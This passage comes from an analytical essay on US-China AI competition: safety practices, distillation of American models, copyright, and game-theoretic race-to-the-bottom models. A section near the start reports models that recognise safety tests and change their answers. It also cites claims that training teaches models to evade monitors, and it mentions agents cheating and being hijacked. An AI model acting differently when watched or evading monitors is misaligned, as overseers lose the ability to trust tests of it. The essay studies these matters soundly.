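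Experts also disagree about how much is lost. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models, and questioned leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argued that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent is allowed to do and whether it runs in an isolated environment. A company that downloads a Chinese model can add such protections itself, but someone who wants to misuse the model will leave them out.

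### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A safety test is useful only if a model behaves the same way outside it. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, used a version of an Anthropic test to put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 recognized the test and changed its responses in 60% of cases, and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 did so in 39%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

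The problem also affects models developed outside China. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training can teach models in general to evade their monitors. Any test that a model can recognize may therefore make it look safer than it is. This matters less for results such as GLM-5.2's work on exploits, since a model that helps with an attack during a test will presumably also help outside it.

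### The grid for practice and behavior

None of these tests measured whether a model would help officials track or profile critics, though company practice provides a little evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost the contract. No comparable refusal by a Chinese developer is publicly known, but a Chinese company would take a much larger risk by announcing one.

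With the earlier evidence on privacy, the other half of the grid looks like this in December 2026:

| Protection | China: company practice | China: models' behavior | US: company practice | US: models' behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users from companies | DeepSeek's use of conversations is similar to OpenAI's; most companies publish little about safety | Agents from Z.ai and Moonshot often cheat; resistance to hijacking varies widely | Anthropic and OpenAI publish the most about safety; other companies vary | Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%; the best closed models resist hijacking well |
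| Citizens from the state | No public record of resisting official demands | Not measured | OpenAI publishes counts of requests; Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use | Not measured |
| The public from misuse or accidents | General pledges; no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek; mostly open weights | GLM-5.2 refuses openly malicious requests but not exploit work, and answers more biology questions than American models | Frameworks at five large developers, some with little force; mostly closed models | Very strong safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI; cheap to break in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
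| The state from speech it dislikes (recorded separately) | Companies test political answers, as the law requires | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models | No comparable legal duty for public chatbots | Fewer such narratives |

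## Whether weaker guardrails make Chinese developers faster

Weaker guardrails speed up a developer only if they give it something it needs and cannot easily get another way. Police video was such an input for Chinese facial-recognition companies. Developers of language models mainly need chips and expert-quality training data. Loose privacy rules provide neither, but copying the outputs of American models partly makes up for a shortage of both.

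### "The new Saudi Arabia"

In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's Chinese business, argued that progress in AI had come to depend less on new ideas than on large amounts of data and hard work. He thought Chinese apps could collect more data partly because China had fewer data protection rules, and wrote, "If data is the new oil, then China is the new Saudi Arabia." China has since passed a national privacy law, but it hardly restrains the police, so police data is a good way to test his claim.

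Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied companies that make facial-recognition software. A company that wins a police contract often gets access to video from street cameras. It can then reuse that video, or software trained on it, in a product for shops. The economists matched 7,837 Chinese companies to their government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to the official register of new software. They called a police contract data-rich if the area had more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer.

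Companies that win police contracts may simply be better companies. To get around this problem, the economists compared contract winners with one another, before and after each company's first police contract:

y_it = Σ β1_T (T_it × Data_i) + Σ β2_T T_it + α_t + γ_i + ε_it

Here y is the number of commercial programs that company i has released by half-year t. T marks the number of half-years before or after the contract, and Data is 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 for a data-scarce one. The term γ accounts for permanent differences between companies, α for changes that affect all companies at the same time, and ε for the remaining variation. β1 measures how much more a company released after a data-rich contract than after a data-scarce one.

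Three years after their contracts, companies with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial programs than expected from these common factors, compared with about 7.7 more for companies with data-rich contracts. The difference of 1.9 programs equals 20.2% of what the companies had released before their contracts. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts, so police in heavily monitored areas are unlikely to have just picked the companies that were growing fastest.

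The study counts programs but does not measure their quality or sales, and the software that sorted the programs by intended customer was right only about 72% of the time. The study also compares Chinese companies with each other, so it does not measure how far ahead of American rivals the police video put them. Still, it is good evidence that premise 3 can be true. Because Chinese citizens have little protection from the state, these companies got video that no private company could have collected on the same scale.

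### Why police video does little for a chatbot

Language models learn from text, code and worked problems, so street video will not help them learn to repair software. Private messages would be more useful, but Qian points out that large Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Rednote block outside crawlers, and that Chinese companies have little reason to share data with each other. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Chinese and American developers therefore pre-train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

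Post-training, which takes a growing share of computing, needs more specialized data, such as a physicist's written solution to a hard problem or a programming task with a reliable automatic check. Shopping records contain neither. American companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay experts to produce this material. *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (Xu 2026), which describes a visit to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, reported that China had no full-fledged industry of this kind. It said one team had tried Chinese suppliers and found their work too poor to use.

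Xu's newsletter, Interconnected, has also carried the opposite view. *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* argues that Chinese developers have the Chinese internet almost to themselves, can also use the global internet, and have better data from particular industries. That data could help a model with Chinese conversation or factory work, but it would help less with the long software tasks on which Chinese models trail most. ByteDance can train on its own videos, but Google can do the same with YouTube, so that advantage comes from owning a popular service, not from weak rules.

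Chinese developers may even get some of their best data from American suppliers. aiproem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* repeats an off-the-record story that an American laboratory might pay about $10 million for a set of labeled data and one or two months of exclusive use, after which Chinese companies could buy part of it for $1–2 million. This is hearsay, although Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the House investigation into Chinese models also raised concerns about American data-labeling companies. If the story is true, the Chinese companies save money by waiting, which does not depend on weak guardrails in China.

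### Copyright: the price of a book

OpenAI and Trump both argued in 2025 that American developers would lose if they had to pay for copyrighted training data while Chinese developers did not. American courts had not yet said whether they had to pay. The first rulings were fairly kind to developers:

- In February 2025, a federal judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had copied summaries from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters to build a competing search tool. It was not a generative model.
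- In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, and could scan printed copies to do so. It had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies.
- Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases.

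Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. The settlement was for how the company had obtained the books. Buying that many books at $30 each would have cost about $14 million.

Chinese law also limits how AI developers can use copyrighted work. The Interim Measures for generative AI require developers to use training data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property, and the Copyright Law has no specific exception for AI training. The best-known Chinese rulings concern Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) because its service generated pictures of Ultraman. A court in Hangzhou later held a platform liable because its users had shared add-on models that generated the character, and awarded 30,000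 yuan. But the Hangzhou court suggested that training on protected works could be fair if the aim was not to reproduce them.

In practice, a Chinese developer has less to fear from copyright holders. DeepSeek openly listed about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library, among the training data for a 2024 model. Premise 3 is narrowly true here, since piracy is cheaper and quicker than buying and scanning books. But a company that can afford to train a frontier model can get books easily, and American developers used pirated ones too. The advantage would become serious if higher American courts required a negotiated license for every work, because some owners would refuse at any price.

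### What American companies and agencies say about distillation

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is the best support for premise 3 because it gives Chinese developers some of the benefit of two things they are short of, the expert data and computing power that went into the stronger model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power and notes that getting around an account ban is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

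Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it says Chinese companies reached the model through resellers and false accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives figures for three of them. The figure for Alibaba comes from a later letter to American officials, which Eastland reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
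|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Coding agents, use of tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning by agents |

Anthropic linked the traffic to the first three companies through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other businesses. Some of the account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations and has not published the underlying records, but OpenAI has made a similar accusation. In February 2026, it told the House Select Committee on China that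 DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits, according to Just Security.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it greatly shortens development and cuts its cost. They also dispute DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million for its V3 model because that figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

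Some of the advisory's claims are hard to reconcile with model release dates. The agencies list models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. All four Claude models on the list came out after R1, and GPT-5, also listed, came out only in August 2025. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions, but they do not say so. They also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect. Anthropic had also switched Fable 5 off for 18 days in June, and Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July.

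The House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee similarly concluded in November that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. Their report draws on the agencies' advisory and on talks with American developers, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

Beijing calls the accusations unfounded, and Alibaba declined to comment on Anthropic's letter. DeepSeek said in material published with its 2025 *Nature* article that R1 had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, though its training text from the web might include some of their output. A research center at Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has used the issue of distillation to bring Congress and the executive branch behind a common agenda. The center may well be right, but American motives do not explain the false accounts.

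### How much ability distillation transfers

The known volumes are large enough to matter for some companies. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. On the same assumption, Alibaba's campaign would have produced roughly 290 to 720 billion. For comparison, the open American model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for a similar stage of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model.

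A controlled experiment shows how uneven the benefits can be. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on reasoning written by GPT, Claude and Gemini models. These are its scores on two mathematics tests, in percent:

| Training | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
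| Reasoning from American frontier models | 51.8–54.8 | 12.1–16.3 |

On easy problems, training on the borrowed reasoning raised the student model's score by about 50 points more than training on final answers alone. On hard problems, it added only one to five points. Kimi K3 has about 900 times as many parameters as this student, so the exact numbers will not apply to it, but the results suggest that copying works best on tasks that are not too hard for the student.

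Frontier models also need reinforcement learning, which copying cannot replace. In this training, a model attempts a task many times and software rewards the attempts that succeed. Beren (2026) explains in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that the model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers are useful mainly for getting it started. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that even this start is optional by training one version with reinforcement learning alone, which worked but was less efficient. Beren works at Zyphra, an American developer that also distills, and so has some reason to play down the practice.

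Lambert agrees that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows, and adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the size of the benefit was unclear from public information, but that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies could follow so quickly. Wildeford, however, argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the benefits accumulate, because a better model today helps its developer build the next one. Anthropic also saw DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers, which brings an American model into reinforcement learning, but Lambert thinks the samples were too few to have much effect.

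Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked leading models to name the developer behind stories and articles written by AI. The models usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's and the writing of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's. Distillation is a likely reason, but a model can learn Claude's style without gaining its ability.

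Hacking tests are more informative about ability. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 did badly at advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block such requests, leaving little for a distiller to copy. The test results fit this explanation. But the House committees report that an American developer found Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. Z.ai is unlikely to have copied much of that ability from filtered public services. Either it developed most of the ability itself, or the model's general coding skill, some of it distilled, carried over to hacking.

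The estimate that distillation recovers about half of a 13-month American lead is therefore best treated as a rough upper limit. A gain of a few months is plausible, especially when a company enters a new area. Xu expects that if American companies blocked distillation completely, independent laboratories would be set back temporarily and those inside large companies would have less trouble. The news about Alibaba, which came out after Xu wrote, suggests that large companies find distillation useful too.

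### Whose guardrail failed?

Distillation itself is lawful and common. Developers use it to make small versions of their own models, and LawAI notes that a White House official has called its legitimate use a "vital part" of creating open models. In Toner's account, the Chinese companies' offense was to breach their contracts by using the American services to build competing products, which the terms forbid.

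There is some weakness on the Chinese side. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2025, bars companies from obtaining another business's data by fraud or by evading technical protections. On its face, that could cover false accounts and disguised traffic. No Chinese regulator is known to have punished a company for distilling an American model, and if the American agencies are right that Beijing probably knew, China failed to enforce its law. That failure has little to do with the rules on "ethics and data" that premise 2 describes, because the data comes from a machine and the injured party is a competitor.

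American companies also left their models fairly exposed to distillation. One network of resellers controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once. The agencies list obvious warning signs, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), such as accounts that run around the clock without human pauses and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately. They advise developers to check identities more carefully and to give suspected distillers altered answers or a weaker model.

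Toner explains that companies have been slow to tighten their checks against copying because stricter checks also block honest customers. Interconnects adds that a developer could offer its best model only inside its own products, but would lose the business of everyone who builds on it. American companies have chosen to accept some copying in return for sales. Looser safety or privacy rules in the United States would not reduce that copying.

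### What Chinese controls cost Chinese developers

Chinese developers also face burdens that their American competitors mostly don't, above all the censorship work that the government's review requires. In one example from Anthropic's evidence, DeepSeek had Claude write politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Censorship also removes text that developers might have used. Xu says the Chinese internet sometimes shrinks.

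The review also takes time. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed at the first attempt for unclear reasons, and that the whole process took months. That is a long delay relative to an American lead of three to eight months, but it does much less to hold back the company's most capable model than to reduce its revenue and feedback from users. While officials test the chatbot, the company can keep training its successor and serve customers abroad.

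China's export controls work in a similar way. The registration required since October 2026 adds paperwork to foreign sales and takeovers but does not stop anyone from training a model. Neither does Beijing's reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, though it probably hurt Chinese startups more, because investors now have to worry that they won't be able to sell to a foreign buyer.

Chinese developers save effort by skipping tests that the most careful American companies run, such as tests of whether a model would help with biological weapons. These tests need specialists and computing time, and a bad result can delay a release. However, an American company can train its next model while it tests the last one, so months of testing do not necessarily set it back by months. Chinese developers spend less effort on catastrophic risks but have to spend some on political ones, and the work on each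 side is too poorly documented to total.

### Where the premise holds

Weaker guardrails made Chinese developers faster in facial recognition, where people had little protection from the state and developers gained a scarce input as a result. For language models, privacy and copyright rules make little difference to speed, but distillation probably saves Chinese developers some months.

That saving depends on having a stronger model to copy. Distillation helps a follower approach the frontier, but it helps less as the gap narrows. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers could catch up with the models already on sale by copying them. To pull ahead, they would need their own research and a great deal of computing power, and weak guardrails provide neither. A distilled model can still surpass the one it learned from. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet,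 which had learned partly from the larger Opus, was for a time the better model. But Anthropic had the chips to keep improving Sonnet.

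## How competition could push safeguards down, in theory

According to premise 4, each country responds to the other by lowering its guardrails. Economists and political scientists have built small mathematical models of such races. Competition lowers safety in most of them, but the size of the effect depends on how close the competitors are, how much each fears losing, and who gets hurt when something goes wrong.

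### Four ideas that people run together

Suppose two countries each require six weeks of safety tests before a company may release a model. One cuts the requirement to four weeks to help its companies, the other responds by cutting its own to three, and the first then cuts to two. This is a race to the bottom because each country cuts in response to a cut the other has made or one it expects the other to make.

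Countries negotiating a shared rule settle for the lowest common denominator, the terms that the least strict country will accept. If one would agree to six weeks of tests and the other only to two, they agree on two. Neither country has to weaken its existing safeguards, since the stricter one can keep its six weeks at home and the other may have required nothing before. The "joint guardrails" that Trump and Xi discussed in November could therefore turn out very weak, even without a race to the bottom.

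In an arms race, rivals build up their capabilities in response to each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as acting mainly to get artificial general intelligence before anyone else. It derives two priorities from this goal, avoiding whatever slows one's own development and slowing competitors. American chip controls serve the second priority. An arms race gives both sides a motive to skimp on safeguards, but they could in principle build fast and still test strictly.

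Competition can also pull standards up. A company that wants to sell in a large, strict market must meet that market's rules, and it may find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere than to make a looser version for other markets. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state whose environmental standards other states later adopted. The law professor Anu Bradford coined "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the similar spread of European Union rules. In AI, rules that affect training are more likely to spread this way than rules about the filter around a chatbot, because a company can easily change the filter from one country to the next, while what a model learns in training stays with it everywhere.

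These processes can reinforce one another. Abiri argues that treating AI as an arms race leads governments to deregulate at home and to weaken or delay concrete commitments abroad, while they all profess support for "responsible AI".

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race to the bottom in AI. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is how well it would do in the race without any precautions, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

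A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, both know that one leads by Δ in capability, and the leader chooses safety s. To win, the follower must choose a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth almost s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if

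s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can hold its safety at Δ/e at most, or at 1 if Δ/e is larger than that:

| Enmity e | Lead Δ | Highest safety the leader can hold | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, if the leader starts with complete safety, the follower can win with safety just under 0.9. Winning would give the follower nearly 0.9, while losing would give it only 0.5, so it cuts its safety to that level. The leader then cuts its own safety to get back in front, and the two keep taking turns until the leader is at 0.2 and the follower at 0.1. The cuts stop there because the follower would get 0.1 whether it won or lost. Both teams end up worse off than if the leader had won with complete safety, which would have given the leader 1 and the follower 0.5.

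A narrow lead and a hated rival are more dangerous together than either is alone. This pattern is more useful than the percentages, which are not forecasts because nobody knows how to measure enmity or capability in these units.

Only the gap between the top two teams matters in this calculation. If an American company is six months ahead of Moonshot but only two weeks ahead of another American company, the two-week lead determines how much safety work it can do without being overtaken. The measured American lead over China would then be a poor guide to the pressure on the leader, unless Washington could make American companies act as one team.

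### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues study larger races by drawing each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is low, teams differ little in capability, so a team can gain a great deal by taking risks, but capability mostly decides the race when µ is high.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each of n teams wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth se. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), again with a maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams grows, because a team that will probably lose anyway risks little by being careless.

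These are the chances of disaster from the paper's formulas when e = 0.5:

| What each team knows | µ = 0.4, two teams | µ = 0.4, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 60% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 82% | 89% | 5% | 4% |
| Every team's | 73% | 87% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams to a race nearly always raises the risk. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

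More surprisingly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when no team knows where it or its rivals stand, because nobody can discover that the race is close and cut safety in response. They think this resembles real AI research, where organizations know their resources but not how hard the task is. Taken literally, the result would be an argument against public leaderboards and government estimates of the lead, but later models give reasons not to take it so literally.

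### What happens when the assumptions change

In this model, making AI safer always slows developers down. That is often realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. But companies also compete to bring new drugs to market, and drug safety has not collapsed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote when all three were at OpenAI, suggests that customers, regulators and the courts have made unsafe products expensive for companies in such established industries.

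The model can be extended to include customers who prefer safe products. If their business restores a share k of the speed lost to safety, the highest level of safety the leader can maintain rises from Δ/e to Δ/(e(1 − k)). With enmity e = 0.5 and a lead Δ = 0.1, that level rises from 0.2 to 0.4 if k = 0.5, and to 1, or complete safety, if k = 0.8.

However, customers reward only safety that they can see and that protects them. A business that uses an AI agent suffers when an attacker hijacks the agent, so it may pay more for one that resists. It loses nothing when the same model helps a stranger make a pathogen. Competition could therefore strengthen the guardrails that protect users while weakening those that protect the public.

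It also matters who a disaster hurts. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong's payoffs imply a disaster affects all competitors equally. That assumption may fit a loss of control over superintelligence, but it is wrong for a data leak. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race in which only the developer that skips safety bears the risk.

With that assumption in Armstrong's model, the follower still gets 1 − e if the leader wins and then fails, so it undercuts the leader only if s − Δ > 1 − e. At e = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, the leader can now hold safety at 0.6 instead of 0.2, because the follower is safe as long as it stays behind and is therefore more reluctant to take over. If the harm falls entirely on outsiders, winning is worth 1 however careless the winner is. The follower then undercuts whenever it can, and the leader can hold only s = Δ,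 or 0.1, even against a rival it barely dislikes.

The model also has a single finish line and a single prize. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI development must work like this. Companies may instead race indefinitely to stay ahead, and latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers because they can use the pioneers' research and learn from the market. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can make companies release AI too early, but that companies may also wait too long to learn from a rival's experiments. A smaller prize works like lower enmity (e) in Armstrong's model. But people act on the prize they expect, so a government that believes "whoever wins AI wins", as Trump put it, will behave as though e were close to 1.

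Finally, the follower must be able to overtake the leader by cutting safety work. A Chinese developer that is short of chips cannot get more by skipping tests. If dropping all its remaining safety work would save it one month, and the leader is three months ahead, the leader does not need to respond. The measured lead of three to eight months is the gap that remains after both sides have spent time on safety work, so it is not quite the same as Δ. American companies' catastrophe tests and Chinese companies' censorship work take different amounts of time, so the underlying lead could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

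### If the follower copies the leader

If a follower advances mainly by distilling the leader's models, the leader gains little by cutting safety to go faster, because a better model soon gives the follower more to copy. The leader also loses little by slowing down while the follower depends on copying. But copying keeps the gap narrow, and a follower that can also do strong research of its own is the close rival that Armstrong and colleagues warn about.

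Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the extreme case where every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. No laboratory can get ahead, and each one's research endangers itself as much as the others, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In Gan's example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming in machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a forecasting group's scenario, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures.

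Actual open releases fall well short of this ideal. They come late, and laboratories keep some research to themselves. Distillation falls even further short, because the leader never agreed to share and gets little in return.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. The first row of the table on enmity and leads is close to this. In another game, the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will too, and otherwise prefers the hare.

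Here are possible payoffs to one developer in each game:

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both developers are careful | 3 | 4 |
| This one is careful and its rival is not | 0 | 0 |
| This one is careless and its rival is careful | 4 | 3 |
| Both are careless | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a careless developer gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival is careless. Trust doesn't change this, because even a developer certain that its rival will be careful does better by being careless. In the stag hunt, a developer does best by being careful if its rival is careful too. If p is the chance that the rival will be careful, being careful has an expected value of 4p and being careless has an expected value of 3p + (1 − p), so being careful is better when p is above one half.

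Askell and colleagues use this kind of calculation to find five things that make cooperation easier: more trust, a larger gain when both cooperate, a smaller loss for a developer that cooperates alone, a smaller reward for cheating, and a worse result when both cheat. The changes can be fairly small. Raising the payoff for being careful alone from 0 to 0.5, for example, makes care in the stag hunt worthwhile when p is above one third. They add that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the other way round. Repeated interaction also helps, because a developer that cheats may face retaliation later.

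Which game the United States and China are playing depends largely on how dangerous the technology is to them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, because it could lead to a war or to an AI that nobody controls. Given those risks, each country would prefer that neither built it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes nearly the opposite, that even an enormous shared catastrophe may not stop competitors from racing. For example, a country might be sure that its rival will go ahead regardless. If holding back would leave the danger about the same, the country would give up the prize without becoming much safer.

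*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would do little harm compared with losing, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If they think it would be ruinous, both pause. In some cases between these extremes, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. In others, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to get ahead. Two of the seven contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the model also includes races that no appeal to self-interest would stop.

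The incentives facing the United States and China can differ from one guardrail to another. Superintelligence that escapes control would threaten both governments, so guarding against it is plausibly a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. Mishandling chatbot users' data doesn't threaten either government, and a company that saves money by being careless has little reason to stop when its rival does.

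### Luck, secrecy and frustrated laggards

In Armstrong's model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A state that is ahead by d, after subtracting safety, wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m measures how decisive the race is. With d = 0.1, the state in front wins 55% of the time if m is 2 and 88% of the time if m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then buys a large improvement in a state's chances.

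How information about rivals' capabilities affects safety also depends on how much luck influences who wins. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information except in highly decisive races, where luck matters little.

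*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can use a new technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. In the model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard cuts corners on safety in the hope of gaining an advantage, so the shared danger can fall once it catches up. Making a technology safer can also backfire, because states may respond by using versions they would previously have considered too dangerous. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard stays away from one kind of technology. The bargain needs no outside enforcer, but when the prize is large, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too wide nor too narrow.

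Secrecy does the most harm when competitors can observe and respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When risk is low, the companies only race. When it is high, mutual restraint is stable and racing is not, and at intermediate risk either can last. Restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide its newest models for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong's model, each team chooses only once, so teams may learn that the race is close but cannot use information to catch a rival cheating.

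Even good monitoring has a drawback. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which presents an earlier model, found that when the danger is high, a company wants to stop only if its rival stops too. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, but somewhat faster news can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simple race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Each unsafe choice also raised that player's risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

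The researchers had expected a higher maximum risk to make players more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

This fits premise 4 fairly well, since people matched a rival's carelessness even at considerable risk to themselves. But it is weak evidence about companies or governments, because findings from unplanned analyses often fail to replicate and the players had no regulators, customers or safety staff to restrain them.

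### Four signs of a real race to the bottom

The first step in checking these theoretical models against the world is to see whether safeguards have fallen. This requires comparing the same guardrail at two dates and allowing for changes in the danger. A company may have lowered its safeguards if it runs the same tests on an AI model that can do ten times as much damage, even though its policy hasn't changed. Replacing a useless test with a better one does not lower them.

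The weakening of safeguards should also come after a rival's move. If an American company drops a safety commitment in March and the Chinese model that supposedly forced the change appears in June, competition is a doubtful explanation. The company could have been reacting to a release it expected, but then there should be some record of that expectation.

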